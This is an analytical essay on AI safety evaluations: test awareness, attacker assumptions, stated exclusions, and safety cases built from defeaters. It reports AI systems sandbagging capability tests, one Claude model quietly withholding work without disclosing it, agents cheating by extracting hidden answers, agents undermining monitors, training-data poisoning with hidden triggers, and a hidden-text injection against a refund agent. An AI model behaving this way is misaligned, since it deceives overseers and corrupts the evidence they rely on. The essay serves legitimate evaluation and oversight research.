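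Researchers can estimate the effect by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and rerunning the same scenarios. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. The method is imperfect because suppressing one internal state may disturb others, but readers would still learn the direction and rough size of the effect, which they can't learn from the 43 percent.

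Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is a particular problem for capability tests because a high score is what raises concern, so a model that does badly on purpose passes. In 2024 Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it find a document stating that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of its abilities. It got 34 percent of the questions right, compared with 99 percent when the document rewarded a high score. Because the document made the incentive unusually plain, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but not how often it would. In its Muse Spark evaluation, Apollo also found that the model underperformed to stay in deployment.

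A model may hold back its abilities without a sinister motive. Anthropic once asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Mowshowitz recounts that Claude improved on existing methods but would not invent new ones, and that Anthropic noticed only three days later, when someone reviewed the notebook by hand. He has some sympathy with the refusal and objects mainly to Claude not disclosing it. Whatever the reason for the refusal, anyone who had judged Claude's inventiveness from that notebook would have underestimated it.

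Evaluators usually respond to a low score by improving the prompts and tools, but this may not help if the model is underperforming on purpose. Comparing its test results with its ordinary work is more promising. A model that fails a biology test but excels at similar biology in ordinary work shows that it is holding back. To avoid detection, it would have to underperform in both places, which would also make it less useful to anyone who wants to misuse it. The comparison protects less well against a model with its own aims, which could hide the ability until it mattered.

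In its August argument, Anthropic relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it accepts that many of its other claims would fail without it. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from tests in which models try to hide what they are doing and do it badly, but a model that was good at hiding might fail these tests on purpose.

### How strong an attacker to assume

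There is a good case for assuming a strong attacker. A system that withstands one will also withstand weaker attackers that use the same routes. Attack methods also improve and spread, while the evaluation stays the same. Weak assumptions have repeatedly misled researchers. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, whose original papers mostly gave attack success rates near zero. Their attacks, which they adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

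But if evaluators assume an expert attacker with the model's weights and unlimited time, every current model fails. Careful and careless developers then get the same result, so nobody can use it to choose between two sets of safeguards. Assuming such an attacker may also lead developers to spend money on the wrong threat. The European certifiers that Anderson described assumed attackers with the skills of an intelligence agency, while bank clerks were stealing cards and PINs.

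That example also shows that adversaries can't be ranked from weak to strong on a single scale. The participants in Anthropic's 2025 challenge were skilled and persistent, but all of them used the access route that the safeguards covered. A contractor with no skill could have bypassed the safeguards by using another route. Assuming more hours or cleverer prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the error was in the assumption about access.

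Evaluators can avoid some of this by reporting how much effort was needed to break the protections, instead of whether they passed. Readers can compare a result like "Four of 339 people got through all eight questions, each after an estimated 33 hours or more, using the guarded interface" with the attackers they have in mind, but they can't do that with "robust to persistent attempts". The same report can give separate results for an attacker who can fine-tune the model and for one who has the weights, even if the second result is just "fails".

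When the adversary is the model itself, there is no equivalent measure of hours. A workable assumption is that the model knows everything published about the tests, and evaluators have to measure how far this knowledge changes its behaviour. No behavioural test would be worth running if they assumed that the model recognises every test and hides perfectly, and assuming that it never recognises a test would contradict Anthropic's own measurements.

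## Threats left out on purpose

Anthropic has not claimed that its models are secure against a state programme that targets the company, and its documents list that attacker as out of scope. A stated exclusion, which engineers also call a non-goal, is a scope gap that evaluators declare by naming a threat and deliberately leaving it out. Declaring the gap doesn't reduce the danger, but it lets readers see which question is still open.

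### Four sentences that look alike

Suppose the evaluators of the online shop's refund agent put these sentences in their report:

| Sentence | What it is |
|---|---|
| "We did not consider employees who misuse the agent." | A stated exclusion: they named a threat and left it out |
| "Customers can reach the agent only through the chat window." | An assumption: they took something as true |
| "We tried 20 requests in Swahili, all machine-translated." | A limitation: they tested something, but weakly |
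| "No test can guarantee that a system is safe." | A disclaimer: words that protect the authors |

If an assumption is false, any conclusion that depends on it fails, whereas a limitation still leaves some evidence. If all 20 Swahili requests got safe answers, the rate of unsafe answers to such requests is probably below 14 percent, but the evaluators have no evidence about employees. The disclaimer is true of every test, so readers can't use it to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

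If evaluators leave a threat out of their tests, they also have to leave it out of their conclusion, or they are making an assumption about it. "We did not consider stolen weights" is an exclusion if the evaluators conclude that users of the public product can't get help with a weapon. If they conclude that the model is safe to release, they have assumed that nobody will steal the weights, or that a theft would do no harm.

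### Reasons for leaving a threat out

Evaluators commonly leave out a threat for one of four reasons, each of which needs different evidence: another assessment covers it, they judge it negligible, they lack the competence or access to study it, or studying it would be inconvenient.

An evaluation that leaves a threat to another assessment depends on that assessment existing, covering the same system, and still being correct. In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a company-wide Risk Report that covered sabotage among other threats. A reader of the sabotage report could reasonably have looked to the Risk Report for chemical and biological weapons. But the filters against those weapons had been off on the contractors' platforms since May 2025, and Anthropic hadn't noticed. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic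 later raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Anyone who had relied on the February assessment then needed to check whether their own conclusion was still correct.

Evaluators who call a threat negligible need an estimate of its size, or at least an upper limit. They should compare it with the total risk they claim. If they put that total at one in 10,000, an excluded threat of one in 1,000 is ten times larger than everything they included. The estimate also goes out of date as models improve, which may have happened to Anthropic's 2025 reason for leaving out state programmes.

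OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company prepares for severe harm from its models, moved nuclear and radiological threats from the categories OpenAI measures before each major release to a list of research topics. One reason it gives is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI's lack of access doesn't make the threat any smaller. The framework also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which do affect the size of the threat. Evaluators who leave out a threat because they lack access should say what they can't do and who could do it instead. When the framework was published, OpenAI still planned to ask US national security officials how best to assess the risk, so it had no result yet.

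Evaluators leave out a threat for inconvenience when testing it would cost too much, take too long or delay a release. This can be a good reason, since no budget covers everything, but it gives no information about the threat, so readers should treat the threat as unexamined. Inconvenience is also awkward to admit in a safety report, which gives evaluators an incentive to offer one of the other reasons instead. A fairly good way to check whether they have done so is to ask for the evidence that the stated reason needs.

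### A C2 rating with the floppy drive disabled

Computer security has the oldest formal system for recording exclusions. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, defined security classes that government evaluators could use to rate products. A class C2 system had to identify each user, let users control who could read their files, record who did what, and prevent one user from recovering another's deleted data.

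The National Security Agency (NSA) gave Microsoft's Windows NT a C2 rating on 31 July 1995. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the evaluators had used two Compaq computers with disabled floppy drives. On an ordinary PC, anyone who could reach the machine could start it from a floppy disk and read, copy or delete files without running Windows NT. The C2 features would then protect nothing, and the intrusion would leave no record.

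The rating didn't cover networks either. *C2 Security*, a page from Microsoft's manual for the later Windows NT 4.0, says that the rating applied to the base operating system and that the networking component was still under evaluation. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) reports that in December 1999 Windows NT 4.0 completed a C2 evaluation that included networked machines. This was more than four years after the first rating.

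The Defense Information Systems Agency nevertheless planned to install Windows NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. A contractor the agency had hired to review the product reported in June 1995 that the floppy weakness left it unable to provide the required C2 features. When a reporter asked about the weakness, Sarah Jane League, the agency's chief information officer, was unaware of the contractor's conclusion. She replied that the agency looked to the NSA on such matters, and that the NSA had just certified the product.

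The certificate was accurate. The NSA told the press that a system could get a C2 rating only if it and its hardware prevented unauthorised starts from a floppy disk, and the two test computers did prevent them. Microsoft's Kenneth Moss said the NSA tended to treat floppy drives as a matter of physical security, which made them the administrators' responsibility. Some critics worked for companies that sold hardware to fix the problem, so they had a motive to exaggerate it, and the attacker had to be in the room with the computer. But the Defense Department bought C2 systems partly to keep its own staff, who were in the room, out of each other's files.

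Buyers could, with some effort, have found out what the rating covered. *Evaluation versus Certification*, another Microsoft text, told them to contact the company's Federal Office for a document listing the evaluated hardware and features. Microsoft was also open about leaving some components out. A support article, *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, says that the company did this "to save time by reducing the load on the NSA", and not because the components would have failed. The NSA had not evaluated those components, so it had not confirmed that they would pass.

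### What a security target contains

The Common Criteria, an international standard that succeeded the Orange Book, moves this information into the evaluation's central document. (The standard is still under revision: ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the fifth edition of its first part.) The document is called a security target. In the Common Criteria (2022), it must describe:

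- the target of evaluation, meaning the product or part of a product under test, and where its boundary lies
- the threats, and what the developer assumes about the surroundings in which customers will use the product
- the protections that the product itself provides, which the evaluators check
- the protections that the surroundings have to provide, which they don't check

The standard gives three reasons for leaving the surroundings unchecked. Its methods suit product development better than the places where people use the products, checking everything may cost too much, and another evaluation may already have checked some of the protections. The first reason corresponds to a lack of competence, the second to inconvenience, and the third to a threat handled elsewhere. The standard doesn't allow evaluators to assume that a threat disappears because it falls outside the boundary.

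The conclusion is therefore that the threats are countered if the product works and the surroundings are as described. Suppose the evaluators are 99 percent sure that the product works, but only 60 percent of customers keep their surroundings as the target describes. Both conditions then hold for a randomly chosen customer with a probability of about 59 percent (0.99 × 0.60). Testing the product more thoroughly could raise this to 60 percent at most.

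The standard also warns against misrepresenting the evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product. Marketing makes that hard to enforce. The evaluation of Windows NT 4.0 covered one version with a particular set of patches, on four models of Compaq server, in six configurations. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* concedes that not all customers will use those configurations but argues that the rating is significant for the others too. This is partly right, because the evaluators had the full source code, and a sound design is still sound on a different computer. But a customer who changes the configuration no longer knows which findings apply.

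For AI models, the boundary usually falls between the model and the tools, permissions and data that a customer connects to it.

### METR and indirect undermining

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally were capable of starting a "rogue deployment", and whether they had a reason and a chance to do so. In a rogue deployment, a group of agents operates autonomously, and no human knows about it or has allowed it. The companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information, on terms that let them redact it. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

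The assessment excludes indirect undermining of human control. For instance, an agent might do poor work on a monitoring system while seeming to do its best. People would then lose some of their ability to oversee AI, even though no agent ran without permission.

METR's alarming finding, that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, holds whatever other dangers there were. The exclusion matters for the reassuring finding in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. That finding depends on the company's ability to investigate, which indirect undermining would reduce.

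METR's evidence puts some limit on how serious the problem was in the months it studied. METR examined the monitoring systems as they were, so its findings about them would reflect some of the damage agents had already done. However, a METR researcher tested the monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic. METR also found that agents were significantly weaker at stealth and strategic judgment than at engineering, and it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

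Other findings, however, show that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Such an agent could leave a company with a monitor that doesn't work, without wanting to escape control. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR describes its focus as agents "intentionally causing harm within an AI company", but this agent might intend no harm.

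The reassuring half is therefore reasonably well supported as a claim about rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but it doesn't bound the risk of losing human control in general. A hurried reader could easily think it does, because METR introduces the exercise as an assessment of "misalignment risks" and doesn't mention the exclusion in the executive summary or the progress report. The progress report even describes the conclusion as bounding risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

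### Whether the excluded threat stays out

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers harm that comes largely from the model's own actions and leaves out threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* had the same exclusion in almost the same words. It seems sensible to have one team study the model and another study criminals.

A criminal who poisons the training data, by slipping in examples that teach harmful behaviour, could produce a model that later does harm by itself. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out sabotage of training, and that its protections could be somewhat less effective against a competent human poisoner. That person's data might include detailed instructions on what to do and how copies of the model should coordinate. Anthropic also finds it hard to fully rule out hidden behaviours that adversaries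 have planted in a model for use inside governments, where it can see little of what the model does.

The consequences for the argument are larger than "somewhat less effective" suggests:

| What Anthropic's argument relies on | If a skilled person has poisoned the training data |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 resembles Claude Opus 4.5, which showed no warning signs | The models may differ in a way that Anthropic never intended and doesn't know about |
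| The model can't work out a complex plan without visible reasoning | The plan may come with the data |
| Copies of the model can't spread a plan widely without someone noticing | Every copy may already have it |
| Researchers who study the model's internals would probably find a harmful goal that is active in many situations | They probably wouldn't find one that stays inactive until a trigger appears |

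Anthropic replies that a detailed plan may have limited use, since the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker didn't foresee. It also filters much of its training data and expects to catch most egregious attempts. The first argument is convincing for a plan with many steps, but less so for a single simple act that needs little adapting, such as overlooking one kind of alert.

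The general test is whether the excluded threat would change the probability of anything that the included argument relies on. To see why, let e be the chance that the excluded threat is present. Let p₀ be the chance of the included harm when it is absent, and p₁ the chance of the same harm when it is present. Then

chance of the included harm = (1 − e) × p₀ + e × p₁

An evaluation that excludes the threat estimates only p₀. This introduces little error if p₁ is close to p₀, because the threat then barely affects the harm under study, or if e is small enough.

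Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophic sabotage is one in 10,000 with clean training data and one in 100 with poisoned data. If the chance of poisoning is one in 100, the true risk is about two in 10,000, twice the estimate that assumes clean data. If the chance of poisoning is one in ten, the true risk is about 11 in 10,000, and poisoning, which the evaluators did not set out to study, accounts for more than nine-tenths of it.

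Many exclusions are reasonable. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong guide to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, notes that the report doesn't cover mass job displacement or models that make up misleading information. Job losses would hardly change the chance that a model sabotages Anthropic's research, so Anthropic can safely leave them to others. Excluding made-up information is less clearly justified, because Anthropic uses Claude models to read transcripts and report suspicious behaviour, and a model that misreports what it has read would make those checks less reliable.

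An included threat can also make an excluded one more likely. Anthropic notes that if a model copied itself to an outside server, criminals might be able to steal it more easily from there. The sabotage report excludes criminals, and a report on criminals might well exclude models that copy themselves. Both reports could be accurate within their scope and still omit the harm that requires both threats.

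When an exclusion fails the test, the evaluators can turn it into an explicit assumption, such as "nobody has tampered with the training data", and give evidence for it. Anthropic's February report lists 13 claims that could plausibly be false and would cast doubt on its reasoning if they were. Some concern weight theft and backdoors in code, but none states that humans have not tampered with the training data. By August, Anthropic had included this threat in its argument, counting deliberately engineered misalignment as one of three parts of the total risk from misaligned models.

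### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy, and persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election.

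The first of OpenAI's two reasons was that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion fails, although the evidence needed to support the exclusion depends on this. If persuasion isn't measurable, OpenAI lacks the means to study it, but if it isn't severe, OpenAI has judged the size of the harm and ought to show the estimate.

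The second reason was that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. All of these are protections rather than assessments. To rely on them, a reader would want to know what share of influence operations the investigations catch, because OpenAI can count only the ones it finds.

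Goldman and Kahn quote people on both sides. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found, for instance, that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch of Brookings objected that the downgrade ignores context, since persuasion may be very dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Her objection is effectively to the threshold, because a definition of severe harm that starts at thousands of deaths excludes harm done to one child at a time.

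In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI left persuasion off even its list of research topics. His complaint seems right, because OpenAI created that list for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, and being hard to measure is a reason to include a capability.

Persuasion also partly fails the separability test. A model's skill at changing voters' minds has little effect on OpenAI's estimates for biological weapons, but a model that is good at changing an engineer's mind could get its own code approved. OpenAI's research list includes long-range autonomy, which it defines to include successful social engineering where needed, and undermining safeguards, which includes deception. Anthropic counts social engineering as a possible contributor to two of its eight sabotage pathways. If models become more persuasive and nobody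 measures it, estimates of how often human reviewers would stop a harmful act become less reliable. OpenAI could have left out elections and kept a test of whether its models can persuade staff.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September, five months after another large developer had dropped the risk from its own. The addition built on DeepMind's research into how to identify and evaluate such manipulation. The other developer's exclusion therefore probably owed more to judgment than to any settled fact about measuring the risk.

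OpenAI has since brought the risk back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four categories of risk. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability levels for it, and says monitoring after release may address it better than testing before release.

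## Recording the doubts that remain in a safety case

A list of exclusions shows which threats the evaluators left out. Readers may still doubt the conclusions about the threats they included, since a proxy task may be a poor substitute for the real one or a red team may have given up too early. In a safety case, developers can record each doubt beside the step of the argument it could undermine. Whoever approves the system can then see what would make the argument fail and what the developers did about each doubt.

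### Claims, arguments and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, mainly for systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) starts from Littlewood and Strigini's point that a failure-free run alone supports only a weak prediction. If engineers are already 95 percent confident that the system contains no critical faults, the same run supports a prediction about ten times as long. Developers need the safety case to justify that confidence.

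A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. Suppose the online shop wants to claim that its refund agent will pay out less than £10,000 a year in refunds the shop does not owe. The shop's team might divide this into smaller claims, one for each cause of a wrong payment: the agent misreads the returns policy, a stranger collects someone else's refund, or the refund tool pays twice. The team then puts evidence under each claim, such as the results of the 200 scripted refund cases.

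The division works only if these are all the causes that matter, so the team also records this condition at the step that divides the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a side-claim. The team can support it with a separate argument, or leave it unsupported and label it an assumption. The team records context there too. If the claim about double payments relies on the £100 limit for refunds without human approval, the team notes the limit so that anyone who raises it can see which claim to check again.

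Each step has to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and the side-claim are true, the larger claim must be true. This is stricter than many people would require. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the smaller claims only strongly suggest the larger one, the step is either fallacious or missing a claim, and that the missing claim may hide a danger. Their rule moves the uncertainty into the evidence and the assumptions, where reviewers can find it, but doesn't remove any of it.

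Recording the doubts also separates what a test measured from what the developers want to know. During the Second World War, analysts counted bullet holes in American aircraft that had returned from missions, and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. Aircraft with heavy engine damage were missing from the data because they had not returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour on the engines rather than the fuselage. A model's score of 30 percent on laboratory questions is also a measurement. Concluding from it that the model could not help a novice make a pathogen requires a further argument about what the questions represent.

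### When to stop looking for doubts

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby want a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that the developers have considered and answered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may stay if the developers have identified them and are confident that they don't matter to the decision. A developer who is 99 percent sure but hasn't looked into a reviewer's objection has not met the standard.

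The standard is very hard to meet for AI. Nobody can observe that no credible doubt remains. Developers can only search for doubts and report that they have stopped finding them, and the search may have missed some. Bloomfield and Rushby also assume a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are, and they discuss AI systems in separate work. AI developers can adopt their method of recording doubts fairly easily, but I would be surprised if any could honestly call a safety case for a large model indefeasible.

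### One defeater from start to finish

A new employee at the shop reads the safety case and adds a note to the scripted refund cases: "None of these customers sends us an attachment." Under Assurance 2.0, the claim that rests on those cases now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the one at the top. The shop can't rely on an unsupported claim until somebody has investigated, though the claim may still be true.

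The team rewrites the note as a defeater it can test: "Hidden text in a receipt can make the agent pay a refund we do not owe." Testers make 60 such receipts, and the agent pays on 9 of them, which sustains the defeater. If the software had discarded hidden text before it reached the agent, the team could have refuted the defeater and kept the record for the next reviewer with the same worry.

The shop changes its software so that the agent receives only the visible text, and none of 300 new receipts succeeds. The team marks the defeater as addressed and describes the change. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of such receipts might still succeed. The team may accept this residual doubt only if the chance of being wrong, combined with the worst consequence, falls below a threshold.

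An attacker who finds a receipt that works will use it again and may post it on a forum, so the shop can't assume that only 1 percent of attempts will succeed. At £100 per refund, 1,000 attempts a year would cost £1,000 at that rate, but £100,000 if they all succeeded. The shop therefore requires human approval once refunds that rest on an attachment reach £150 in a week. As long as that limit holds, the loss can't exceed £7,800 a year however well the trick works, so the team accepts the doubt.

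Bloomfield and Rushby class a doubt as significant if it exceeds the threshold on its own. Developers must eliminate or mitigate significant doubts. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it, so someone must track their total. Negligible doubts stay below it even in large numbers. The shop can accept one doubt worth £7,800 but not two. The acceptance covers only refunds. If hidden text could make the agent reveal a customer's address, that would be a defeater for a different claim.

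### Who raises the doubts

Developers who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares them to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm if a prosecutor argues the other side. It recommends that the team search for defeaters first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then by outsiders, with repairs after each round. It cites an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

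A defeater may contradict a claim, question the evidence for it, or deny that the evidence supports it. The last kind is easy to misread as contradicting the claim. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion (METR 2026). This objection does not mean that METR found the risk to be high.

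### Ten assumptions behind capability tests

Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions a developer needs to argue that a model is safe because it failed a capability test. There are three for existing models.

| Assumption | If the danger is human misuse | If the danger is an AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The threat list is complete | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators can find every route that attackers could find; harder against governments | Much harder, since the system may notice routes that people don't |
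| The proxy tasks are valid | Potentially justifiable, with enough knowledge of the attackers | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
| Evaluators brought out the model's abilities | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators have more access than attackers | Unclear how, since they would need to get close to the model's true limit |

All three would be side-claims in Assurance 2.0. The claim that the list is complete belongs where the developer divides "safe" into separate threats, and the claim that the proxy is valid belongs where the developer draws a conclusion about danger from a measured score. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, for conventional systems, diligently using a well-accepted hazard analysis method might support the claim that a list is complete. No hazard analysis method is well accepted yet for frontier AI, so Anthropic has to argue that its eight pathways are sufficient.

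Developers also use today's tests to judge whether the next model will be safe to build. They look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This takes seven assumptions:

1. The threat list covers the next models as well as the current ones.
2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursors.
3. The dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursors.
4. Evaluators bring out the precursors fully.
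5. The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
6. Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms.
7. Forecasts based on the tests are accurate.

The assumptions about threats, proxies and elicitation face the same difficulties as before, with more uncertainty. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to track the inputs, especially if developers have to report them honestly. They don't think anyone can currently justify assuming that precursors must come first or that the gap is wide enough, because nobody can reliably predict the order in which abilities appear. They want regulators to stop development when a developer can't justify its assumptions.

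Forecasts also lack a track record, and a record is hard to build. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR projected an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours under the standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures. It rose to 71 hours when those attempts were discarded and to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The forecast therefore looks about right under the standard method but far too low under the other two.

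### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an "inability" argument, which holds that a model lacks the ability to cause harm, in this case through cyberattacks. Since nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, part of the argument relies on people responding to a new kind of attack within seven days, with one day to detect it, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline.

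This fragment has seven elements: three claims with their evidence, and four side-claims. The researchers gave them invented probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives 17 percent confidence that the seven-day limit holds. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100 percent. Here the doubts come to 150 percent, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. To reach 95 percent by multiplication, each element would need

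0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3 percent

A full safety case has far more than seven elements, and the researchers doubt that anyone could be that confident about, for example, whether executives would switch off a profitable model.

Both methods assign lower confidence to more thorough arguments. If the developer deleted the shutdown step from this fragment, the product would rise from 17 to 31 percent, although the argument would be worse. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note saying that they no longer recommend either method for general use, because they have developed more precise ones that account for how the claims support each other.

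The underlying difficulty arises with any method. If a conclusion needs seven things to be true, and nobody knows how their failures are related, the doubts about them must total 5 percent or less to guarantee 95 percent confidence in the conclusion. Developers can increase confidence in a claim by supporting it in more than one independent way. For example, if two ways of detecting a new attack each work 80 percent of the time and fail independently, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time.

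Someone also has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 expert roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave an estimate, saw a summary of the others' answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold up. It rated seven between 62 and 73 percent, including the doubts that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It rated the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19 percent.

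Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. The panel is therefore repeatable, but it could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model share its mistakes whatever roles they play. The seven estimates are also close together, which suggests that the panel hardly distinguished one doubt from another. The Metaculus result is some evidence of skill at forecasting public events, but a question about a company's internal conduct may never get a public answer against which to score forecasts.

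Practitioners are generally sceptical of such numbers. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The researchers themselves conclude that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument, but not for measuring how safe a system is.

They also propose an order for investigating defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument. For the rest, with equal weights, they calculate

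priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort

In their example, the doubt about whether people would detect a new attack within a day scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure under pressure scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85, so the doubt about detection ranks first.

Adding the two terms is questionable because a defeater with the same probability and effort as the detection doubt, but no effect on confidence, would score 1.25 and still rank above the shutdown doubt. The researchers notice that probability dominates the other term and advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights. Multiplying probability by the damage the defeater would do to the argument if it held would avoid the problem.

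The doubt about detection also shows a limit of residual doubts. To accept this doubt, developers have to estimate the harm from a new kind of attack that goes unnoticed for more than a day, but they can't foresee what that attack would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, which would mean arguing that society could absorb the harm, whatever form it took.

### OpenAI's answers to METR's checklist

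Some doubts concern facts that only the developer knows. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits the answers with increasing METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR also relied on assertions from OpenAI for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and this time METR published a summary of them beside the assumptions they support. These are four of the five:

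| What METR's conclusion assumes | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training did not make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model is not unexpectedly good at sandbagging or tampering | Its abilities fit the trend in training compute |
| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that contradicts them, and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
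| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Readers can't verify them either, but they can work out how much METR's conclusion depends on each one. The assertion about techniques matters a great deal. METR judged that models with a time horizon below 20 hours would still pose little risk from the threats it studied, and its projected upper bound was about 13.4 hours. If OpenAI had an undisclosed technique that raised the projection by half, the upper bound would be about 20 hours, leaving no safety margin.

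Readers can also ask how likely OpenAI would be to give the same answer if that answer were false. Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident that training put no pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and that OpenAI would always say so if it were true. If OpenAI would also say so half the time when it was false, through error or wishful thinking, its answer raises the reader's confidence to 95 percent. If OpenAI would say so only one time in ten when it was false, its answer raises the reader's confidence to 99 percent.

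An honest company is more likely to be wrong when a claim covers many people and systems. A few people can know whether they shared a technique, but to establish whether a model ever performs a security-critical function without oversight, a company has to know what thousands of staff and programs do. Early in 2026 Anthropic would probably have said in good faith that its filters against biological weapons covered everyone who had no exemption, and it would have been wrong about some 50,000 contractors. If a company puts specific assertions in writing, insiders and later investigators at least have something they can prove false.

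The agreement between evaluator and developer also matters. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) understood this approval as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for such work, although companies have provided access and free use of their models.

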